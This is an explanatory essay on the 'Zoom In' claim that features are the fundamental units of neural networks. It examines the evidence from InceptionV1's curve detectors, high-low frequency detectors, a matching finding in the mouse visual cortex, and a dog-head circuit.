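# Features as the fundamental units of neural networks: the first claim of "Zoom In"

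## What the claim says

Artificial neural networks learn from examples, so even the people who build one do not know in advance how it will arrive at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside the trained network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about what those computations consist of. The essay, by six people then working at OpenAI, appeared in the online journal *Distill* on 10 March 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the research programme introduced by the essay among the field's foundations.

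"Zoom In" makes three claims. The first is that features "are the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they "correspond to directions", and that they "can be rigorously studied and understood". The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which are small calculations that each produce one number, called an activation. A neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An automatic training procedure adjusts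 the weights over many examples until the network's answers are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron will compute, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out.

The essay's examples come from InceptionV1, a 2015 image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. A "neuron" here means one such set of weights, so a neuron that responds to curves can detect them anywhere in the image.

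### Features and directions

The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that turns each image into a single number. This definition alone is very broad, since the average brightness of a photograph would satisfy it. Olah and colleagues narrow it by adding that the features of a neural network are directions, and often individual neurons. A neuron still counts as a feature under the narrower definition if nobody understands its behaviour.

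The claim gets its substance from the term *meaningful feature*, which means a feature that genuinely responds to a property of the input that someone can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Such a feature may be noisy or imperfect. A *pure* feature responds to only one underlying property. Its opposite is a polysemantic feature, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

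A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the layer has n neurons, an image produces a list of n activations, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a direction is another list of n numbers, d = (d₁, …, dₙ). The value of the feature for that image is the dot product of the two:

feature value = d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

If an image gives the two neurons in a layer activations of 1 and 2, the feature value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The first neuron alone is the direction (1, 0), and its value is 1. If another image gives activations of 2 and 1, the first neuron's value doubles to 2, while the value along (0.6, 0.8) only falls from 2.2 to 2.0. Two images can therefore have nearly the same feature value even when a single neuron's activation differs a great deal between them.

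Defining features as directions excludes properties that a layer stores in a form no single weighted sum can recover. For instance, exactly one of two neurons could be active when a property is present, and both or neither when it is absent. Directions are still a natural guess because every neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can detect a property that lies along a direction in a single step.

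### Four statements in one

The claim bundles together four statements, any of which could be false while others held.

The claim that features are *meaningful* concerns what neurons and directions respond to. "Zoom In" makes this claim about the typical case, so a few attractive examples cannot establish it. After thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, its authors came to believe that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. They add that understandable does not mean simple, and that many neurons looked mysterious at first. Because they allow for exceptions, refuting the claim would take a representative sample of neurons that were mostly baffling, rather than a single baffling neuron.

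The claim that researchers can establish such meanings *rigorously* is about methods. A network could be full of meaningful features that nobody could tell from lookalikes, so supporting this claim requires tests that a wrong description would fail. Olah and colleagues want interpretability to adopt the standards of natural science and make falsifiable claims about particular networks. They argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights.

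The claim that features are *directions* is about geometry, and supporting it requires evidence that weighted sums capture the features better than other structures do. A researcher could correctly identify what a neuron detects and still be wrong that features are directions, if the network stores other properties in another form.

*Fundamental* is the hardest word to define, and the glossary has no entry for it. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) took it to mean that features cannot be separated into simpler, distinct factors, and compared features with cells. The comparison arguably suits a weaker reading, because cells have parts, and biologists treat them as units because much of what organisms do can be understood at that level. On either reading, finding meaningful features is not enough to show that features are fundamental, since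 a network might contain hundreds of curve and ear detectors and still do most of its computation in ways that nobody could describe in those terms.

"Zoom In" presents the claim under the heading "Three Speculative Claims", in a section modelled on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things; that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two ideas, but the third was wrong, because cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even at the risk of a similar error.

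*Zoom In* also presents its claims as both empirical claims about the nature of neural networks and normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. If features turned out to be a convenient but imperfect way of dividing up a network, the empirical claim would fail, but the normative one might still hold. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend a position close to the normative one. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a proposed set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The drawback of making both claims is that a defender can fall back on usefulness whenever the evidence counts against the empirical one, so it matters which claim a given result supports.

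### The disagreement in 2020

"Zoom In" describes a research community divided on whether meaningful features exist. Many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as almost trivial, and standard accounts of deep learning described networks as detecting a hierarchy of features, from edges to parts to objects. Many others were deeply sceptical. Some argued that networks respond mainly or only to texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive. Others argued that interpretable features matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread neurons that seemed interpretable. "Zoom In" calls many of the sceptical papers nuanced, but notes that media articles had embraced strong versions of their claims and that the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture was quite common.

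The best-known evidence on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which tested InceptionV1 under its other name, GoogLeNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues showed people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 68.8% of GoogLeNet's and 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a later network, matched the texture. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with scrambled textures raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture comes more from the training images than from the network's design.

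Researchers have since disagreed about the size of that preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two kinds against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by shuffling small patches of the image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original mixed images are hard to recognise. With all 1,000 labels available, CNNs named the shape category in about 4% of cases and the texture category in about 21%. But Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, pointed out that shuffling patches may do more damage than smoothing. When they compared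 blurring with distortion at similar estimated losses of category information, all five CNNs they tested relied more on texture.

It is unclear how much this matters for the first claim. All four groups measured the answers of whole networks, and a network can contain a neuron for shape even if other signals outweigh it in the final answer. People can also describe textures in words, so a neuron that responds to fur is a meaningful feature by the essay's definition, and a network made entirely of texture detectors would still fit the claim. A strong texture bias would, however, undermine descriptions of neurons as object detectors, such as dog detectors.

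The argument about importance concerns class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category than to the rest. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that class selectivity is a poor guide to how important a neuron is to the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which came out a few months after the essay, reports a follow-up in which researchers penalised class selectivity during training. Class selectivity proved unnecessary, and in some cases it impaired the networks. These findings don't count heavily against calling features fundamental, because a neuron can be meaningful without being class-selective. For example, a neuron that detects curves responds to plates, wheels and snakes alike, so it scores low on class selectivity but is still easy to describe.

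Olah and colleagues thought part of the trouble was that people lacked clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". The two are also hard to tell apart in practice. Nearly every photograph of a dog contains fur, so a fur detector and a dog detector will be active on many of the same photographs, and a researcher who sees only those photographs cannot tell which one a neuron is. Telling them apart takes images with only one of the two properties, such as a fur coat or a bronze statue of a dog.

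### A part of the network or a property of the image

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, noticed that the essay uses it in two senses, and Williams and colleagues developed the point in 2025. In "features are connected by weights", a feature is a part of the network. In the essay's mention of neurons for "dog related features, including heads", a feature is something in the picture. Philosophers of mind already called the first the *vehicle* of a representation, meaning the internal component that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. They called the second its *content*, meaning the external thing or property that the vehicle represents, such as a dog's head. Geirhos and colleagues had guarded against the same confusion in a footnote, using "feature" only for what a network learns and "cue" for properties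 of objects.

Most of the first claim uses "feature" to mean a vehicle, the part of the network that represents something, rather than the content it represents. Only a vehicle can be a direction, because a direction is a list of numbers in a layer of InceptionV1 and a dog's head is not. Only vehicles can be the units of a network, because weights connect neurons and directions, not the ears and snouts they represent. The claim brings in content when it calls features "meaningful", since a meaningful feature is a vehicle whose content people can name. Rigorous study involves both senses, because it has to match a given vehicle with the right content.

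Whether InceptionV1 represents dogs or only fur is a question about content, as was most of the 2020 argument over texture. Whether the network's vehicles are single neurons or combinations of neurons is a separate question. Later papers define "feature" differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as a property of the input that a model encodes, while *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a purely geometric part of the network and leaves its meaning to be shown by further evidence.

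That further evidence is hard to get, because identifying a vehicle does not show what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Possible answers include the inputs that activate it, the outputs it helps to produce and its relations to other parts of the network. These can imply different contents. For example, a neuron might be active mostly on photographs of dogs, while the later neurons that depend on it use its signal to recognise fur of any kind.

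## Curve detectors and the seven tests applied to them

Ten neurons in mixed3b, one of InceptionV1's early layers, respond most strongly to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, so one might respond to the top of a circle and another to its left side. Olah and colleagues call such a set a family, and used this one as their first example of meaningful features. They exclude from the family neurons for circles, spirals or S-shapes, which use curves as parts of something larger, and neurons for straight lines or sharp corners.

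Curves suited the dispute of 2020 because they lie between edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and objects such as ears and cars, which many researchers doubted they detect. Curve detectors were also practical to study, because a computer can draw any number of curves of known radius and orientation, and their layer, mixed3b, is close enough to the pixels for researchers to follow every connection back to the image. They are a less trivial finding than they sound, because training rewarded InceptionV1 only for classifying photographs correctly, and detecting curves in natural photographs was a hard problem for conventional computer vision.

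Later in 2020, the team published a full study of the ten neurons. It split the claim that they detect curves into four propositions. *Causality* means curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, make the neurons fire (produce an activation above zero). *Generality* means the neurons respond to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. *Purity* means the neurons have no second, unrelated function. *Family* means that together they cover every orientation. "Zoom In" had offered seven arguments for curve detectors, four based on how the neurons respond to images and three on the weights, and no single argument supports all four propositions.

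### Images made by optimisation

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, the curve neuron the team studied most closely, show clocks. A researcher who saw only those photographs might mistake the neuron for a clock detector. Feature visualization avoids this problem by building an image from scratch.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with random noise. The network processes the noise, and the neuron outputs some activation. A program then calculates the gradient, which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, runs the new image through the network and repeats the process. If x is the image, a(x) the neuron's activation, ∇a(x) the gradient and η a small step size, the basic step is:

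new x = x + η ∇a(x)

This basic version usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) used it on the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet, they got what they call a "rubbish example". To suppress these patterns, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, resize it by up to 5% and rotate it by up to 5 degrees, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the neuron strongly when slightly displaced. They also adjust the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of pixel by pixel, scaled so that the fine waves do not dominate. Their images took 2,560 steps.

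Such constraints could in principle create what the researchers think they have found. Adding a learned model of real photographs makes the images more realistic, but it is then unclear what came from the neuron and what came from the model. Small shifts and rotations are much less risky, because they contain no information about curves and the same settings produce very different images for other neurons.

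The procedure reliably produced curves for the curve neurons. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. It at least shows that 3b:379 does not need a clock to fire. But an optimised image shows only what activates a neuron most, and something else might activate it almost as much. To check for this, the team optimised several images at once with a diversity term, which penalises similarity between them. In 2017 the same technique had corrected a misreading of a neuron in a later layer. A single image suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads, but the diverse images suggested fur, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a fur-like texture. The diverse images for the curve neurons still all showed curves.

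This is good evidence against a second stimulus that activates the neuron about as strongly. It is little evidence about weaker stimuli, because the optimisation would never select them, and later studies have questioned how well optimised images predict a neuron's behaviour. The images also contain an unexpected row of short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team calls *combing*. These lines may reflect the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors, but the team had no favoured explanation.

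### Photographs and neuron 3b:379

Dataset examples show how a neuron responds to the kind of images it was trained on. The team sampled crops of ImageNet photographs across the whole range of 3b:379's activations. Each crop covered the area that affects the neuron at one position. The strongest activations came from curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Crops near the threshold for firing mostly showed straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative values, before the rectifier set them to zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation. A neuron that detected clocks would not be expected to show this gradation.

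The neuron fires in 11% of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. To check how well its activations match human judgement, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled over 800 crops by hand without seeing the activations. He sampled a fixed number from each band of 100 units of activation so that the rare strong activations were well represented. His four labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", the last for curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly, the crop was reliably a curve.

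But many of the crops that activated the neuron more weakly had neither of the first two labels. The team investigated them with *attribution*, which multiplies the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to calculate how much it contributed. When the team turned these contributions into images, many of the crops appeared to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. The team suggests that the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. That may be right, but attribution is a poor way to settle it, because the previous layer also contains curve detectors, and an image of their contributions will show curves even where they have misfired. Labels from a second person would have been better evidence.

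A more serious difficulty is that, when the labels are weighted by how often each level of activation occurs in ImageNet, most of the crops labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributes this partly to labelling error and partly to the rarity of clear curves. In a hypothetical example, a million crops barely activate a neuron and 1,000 activate it strongly. If the labeller marks 1% of the first group as curves, by mistake or because of a faint arc, that makes 10,000 curves. If 90% of the second group are curves, that adds only 900. Over nine-tenths of the labelled curves then barely activate the neuron, even though strong activation usually indicates a curve.

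For this reason the team did not report recall, the share of all curves that a detector catches, since errors among the weak cases would have swamped it. They used the contribution to expected activation instead. The expected activation is the neuron's average output, and each level of activation a contributes its size multiplied by its probability:

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

A level of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 crops contributes 0.5 to the average, the same as a level of 5 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

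Counting activations this way makes sense because neurons in the next layer multiply the activation by a weight, so an activation of 500 affects their sums 100 times as much as an activation of 5, and an activation of zero adds nothing. The team found that the neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, for which the strongest 19% of firings supply half of the expected activation, so the measure doesn't depend on just a few extreme cases. It may even understate the importance of strong activations, because some later max pooling steps keep only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

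However, expected contribution estimates how much of the neuron's output comes from curves, not what share of curves it detects (recall). A neuron that did not respond to half of all curves could still score 100%. So the 55% supports the view that curves are the main thing 3b:379 signals, but it does not show that the neuron detects most curves. The other 45% of the output comes from crops that a person did not label as curves. The team attributes that remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, but this part of the evidence for purity most needed an independent check.

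### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team varied the radius and orientation of simple drawings of curves and recorded each neuron's response. In drawings, the curve's measurements are known and it can be shown without the wheel, plate or other object it would usually belong to in a photograph. Some drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and these had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's optimised image. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made little difference. These drawings are the best evidence for generality, and they also support causality because the neurons responded to curves that were not part of an object.

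The team also tested shapes that are nearly curves. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations partially activated the neurons, which makes some sense because a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius. A sharp angle activated them when one arm lined up with the curve they respond to, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corner. The neurons therefore respond to shapes that resemble curves, and their response increases with the resemblance.

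The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team calls the neurons "fragile and non-robust" and suspects that changes to individual pixels would reveal worse problems. "Curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's typical behaviour, and predictions based on that label could be badly wrong for a particular image.

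Drawings can also mislead, because they test only the properties a researcher thinks to vary. In drawings, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. But the photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They also admitted that in this layer, where shapes give way to objects, choosing between two such descriptions is partly a judgement call.

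The fourth argument, joint tuning, compares neurons within the family. The researchers took photographs that activate one curve neuron and rotated them. The neuron's activation fell gradually, and the neuron with the next orientation began to fire. A plot of activation against angle (a tuning curve) has a smooth bump for each neuron. This shows that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but the drawings are still needed to identify that thing, because everything else in the photograph rotates along with the curve.

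"Zoom In" says that the ten neurons together cover all 360 degrees, which is only roughly true. The full study found two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The team's partial explanation is that other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the test with drawn curves and found the same gaps, along with curve detectors that fill several of them but are spread over more than one neuron.

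### Reading and rewriting the weights

The remaining arguments concern the network's internal structure. The layer before mixed3b, mixed3a, contains cruder curve detectors. The weights from one of these to a curve neuron in mixed3b form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons have the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, so the later neuron in effect adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, using four detectors at right angles to each other, that the whole pattern rotates with the neuron's orientation.

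The weights provide evidence for causality that images cannot, because they show why curves make the neuron fire. They also help test whether the neuron is pure, since a second function would need weights to support it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they do not know how much the small weights matter, and that polysemantic neurons suggest they could matter a lot. They also point out a problem with the method. Because a narrow layer separates the two sets of curve detectors, researchers multiply the weights on either side of it and ignore the rectifier in between. In neurons that detect object boundaries, this can hide a strong influence, because an earlier neuron excites the later one in some images and inhibits it in others, and the two effects cancel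 out.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, examined what justifies leaving connections out of such an account. They randomly chose 60 neurons from each of several image classifiers, including an Inception network. For each neuron, they deleted between 1% and 99.9% of the connections leading to it and compared its activations on 2,000 photographs before and after. Small sets of connections often reproduced the activations well, but neurons differed greatly in how many connections they needed. Ignoring small weights is therefore a reasonable shortcut, but researchers still have to check it for each neuron.

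The sixth argument is that later neurons use curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector, for instance, combines curve detectors of different orientations, each at the matching position around a ring. This helps with the problem of content, because a neuron's inputs and its uses could suggest different meanings, but here both suggest curves. However, researchers identified the circle and spiral detectors largely from optimised images and photographs. If those methods were misleading about curves, they could be misleading about circles too.

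The last argument is the most demanding. If the team understood how the network detects curves, they should be able to write the weights themselves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021), and their artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah says in his Alignment Newsletter summary that the network has around 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set them without looking at the originals.

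The algorithm starts with Gabor filters, which detect small edges at particular orientations. These combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curves. These few steps can account for 50,000 parameters because most neurons are rotated copies of others, so understanding one copy is enough to understand the rest. Shah estimates that this reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

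The reimplementation proves that the algorithm the team inferred from the weights can detect curves. InceptionV1 probably works the same way, because its weights show similar patterns, but the reimplementation doesn't prove this, since two different programs can give the same answers. The handwritten version also couldn't cope with varied colours and textures. "Zoom In" claims that the original neurons can, so the reimplementation is missing whatever gives them that ability.

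### When the evidence is good enough

Olah and colleagues argue that if many different tests all give the same answer, researchers are unlikely to have missed anything big. They do not claim that any single test is conclusive, and they allow that even after all the tests, a curve neuron might respond to something else that is rare or activates it only weakly. They do claim that the evidence meets the standards of neuroscience, from which they borrowed dataset examples, synthetic images and tuning curves.

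Work from neuroscience gives this some support. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* applies a physiologist's methods to AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, by showing it simple closed shapes used in experiments on V4, a visual area of the primate brain. Many units responded selectively to the curvature of boundaries wherever the shape appeared, and some were nearly as selective as exemplary V4 neurons. The study does not test the ten neurons in mixed3b, but it makes it seem less likely that curve detectors are a product of one team's methods.

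Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when they can fail independently, as some of these can. A researcher who looked only at photographs might mistake a curve detector for a clock detector, an error that drawn curves cannot cause. With drawn curves alone, the researcher might mistake a detector of cup rims for a curve detector, but could correct this by checking photographs. Still, the seven arguments are not fully independent. Researchers also use feature visualization to identify the earlier and later neurons in a circuit and to display attributions, so a systematic fault in it would weaken several arguments at once. Few neurons will ever be studied this closely. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, though they maintain that they had understood the basics at first glance.

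Predictions that could fail are a stronger safeguard. The researchers expected families like those in InceptionV1 to appear in a network whose design forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, and Olah and colleagues report that the corresponding layer did contain curve detectors. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the informative result is that one of the copied shapes was a curve. Editing a network is a more direct test. In his talk, Olah reports that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

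The curve circuit allows an equally specific test. The cruder detectors in mixed3a respond to curves in their own orientation and also, weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The detectors in mixed3b do not have this second response. If the negative weights between opposite orientations remove it, deleting those weights should bring it back. If it did not come back, the team's account of the circuit would be wrong on that point, no matter how many other tests it passed.

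## High-low frequency and dog-head detectors, and how far image evidence can be trusted

Olah and colleagues took their second example, high-low frequency detectors, from neurons that had confused them at first. Their first example, curve detectors, was easier to predict. Researchers might have guessed that a vision network would contain them, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. If curve detectors were the only example, the methods might still work only on neurons that researchers already expect, which would be weak support for a claim about neural networks in general.

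### Fine detail on one side, smoothness on the other

Spatial frequency is how closely packed the light and dark variations in an image are. It is high in feathers or woven cloth and low in a clear sky or a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues describe fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, that respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. The same contrast appeared in all the images they optimised for these neurons, even when they added a term that rewarded diversity.

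The photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons often showed a sharp object, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. But the neuron also responded to the text of a watermark and to the line where a music player's brushed metal met its shiny screen. Schubert and colleagues do not count these neurons as boundary detectors, because a change in frequency can activate them where no object ends. If their description is right, the neurons should also not respond to a boundary between two equally smooth objects.

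To test the description, the team drew patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other. They varied the pattern's orientation, and they also varied the ratio between the two frequencies to see whether a neuron's preferred orientation held for more than one pair. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees.

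The weights suggest that these detectors get their orientation mainly from how their inputs are arranged in space, rather than from earlier neurons that already have an orientation. Nearly all of the strong weights come from two groups of unoriented neurons in the previous layer, one responding to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. All the detectors use the same two groups, in different arrangements. For example, a detector might be excited by the fine-texture group on the left and inhibited by it on the right, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture group.

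Schubert and colleagues checked that the groups were real with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. If w(c, p) is the weight from earlier neuron c at position p to one detector, the approximation is:

w(c, p) ≈ h(c) × H(p) + l(c) × L(p)

The numbers h(c) and l(c) measure how much neuron c belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and they cannot be negative. H and L are maps of where each group excites or inhibits the detector, so they can have either sign. Detectors with different orientations share the same groups but have different maps. The factorisation recovered both groups. When the team tested them on drawn waves, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

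Each group is a direction, as "Zoom In" uses the term. The five largest weights in the high-frequency group range from 0.55 to 0.93, so no single neuron represents the whole group.

One limitation of the method is that it ignores the rectifier between layers. Another is that InceptionV1 has a narrow layer at this point whose structure resembles the factorisation, which may make the result look cleaner, but the team found similar groups in networks without that layer. They also found an exception in InceptionV1, an earlier neuron that already detects contrasts between textures and so has a spatial structure of its own, but its weights suggest that it mainly contributes as a high-frequency detector.

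The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mostly as evidence of boundaries. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest overall connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these detects vertical boundaries and is excited by a change in frequency across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer detail. It also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Other neurons use the detectors in reverse, as a sign that a region continues. The remaining uses include detecting bumps, curve-like shapes and textures.

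There is less evidence here than for curve detectors. The team looked at the photographs that activated a neuron most, without sampling the weaker activations that had complicated the interpretation of curve neuron 3b:379, and they did not report a handwritten version of the circuit. But the weights are strong evidence, because the same two groups recur in mirrored arrangements across a whole family, which would be odd if the neurons were detecting something else.

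### A counterpart in the mouse brain

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in brains after it was first seen in artificial networks would be extremely strong evidence for their third claim, that different networks learn similar features. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a close match in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*.

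They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's response. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after adjusting for noise. For each neuron they tested, they then used the model to make the image predicted to excite it most, along with 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response. They showed these images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced, on average, 75% of the response that the best image did, so the model's predictions largely held in living brains.

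For many neurons, the varied images had the same two-part structure. One part of the neuron's field of view had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop of a particular texture. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole field with texture. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part was tuned to higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part.

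Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes and used the model to predict which images each neuron would prefer. For 99.1% of neurons, the preferred image contained a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. In the Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026), Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says that these are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background.

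The paper says that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and cites the 2021 article. However, both sides of the detector in InceptionV1 respond to frequency in general, whereas in the mouse the low-frequency side needs a particular pattern. A difference in frequency defines the artificial detectors, but the mouse neurons only tend to prefer one, and some prefer a boundary between two orientations.

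The researchers made the comparison after finding the structure, so it did not test a prediction stated in advance, and they ran the stripe experiment only in the model. Still, recordings from living mice support the two-part structure, and the researchers found it without looking for high-low frequency detectors. That makes it less likely that the category is just a pattern Schubert and colleagues read into fifteen neurons.

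### The dog-head detector

The third example in "Zoom In" is a neuron in a later layer that Olah and colleagues believe responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Of the three examples, it is the closest to the objects that sceptics doubted networks could detect. Its optimised image has impossible geometry, but Olah and colleagues consider it very informative about what the neuron detects, and they say that the dataset examples confirm this reading. "Zoom In" calls the two methods together "already quite a strong argument", because the optimised image shows what causes the neuron to fire, while the dataset examples show how it behaves in practice and whether anything else activates it.

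"Zoom In" proposes two further tests but reports results for neither. Researchers could render a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles, as they had drawn curves at many orientations, and edit the weights to see whether the neuron changes as expected.

"Zoom In" reports a circuit for detecting dog heads in InceptionV1. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and the final neurons respond to both. The positions of the weights fit this account. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side, and the final neurons combine the pathways so that the snouts from both end up at the same point. More direct routes also bypass the two pathways.

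The circuit is good evidence that the neuron doesn't only detect fur, since a fur detector would not need separate left and right pathways or a way to combine them so that the snouts line up. Olah later reported that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused errors on animals facing right, which also supports part of the account. This evidence does much less to show that the neuron detects dogs in particular, because foxes and bears have snouts too. Researchers identified the parts of the circuit largely from optimised images and photographs, so the account depends heavily on how far those images can be trusted.

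### What people learn from the images

Researchers can measure how well images explain a neuron by asking people to predict how it will respond. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a channel of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

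Some of the results favour "Zoom In". Optimised images clearly helped, experts did no better than other people, and channels picked for their clarity gave about the same results as random ones. But Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best possible performance. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, so the scores show how well people can tell extremes apart and provide little evidence about the cases in between.

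*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a trial of the same kind to show another problem. All the weakly activating images in it relate to corn, so a participant can rule out the new photograph that matches them and pick the other one without knowing what the neuron detects. This probably inflated the 2020 scores too, but it cannot fully explain them. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people still scored 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

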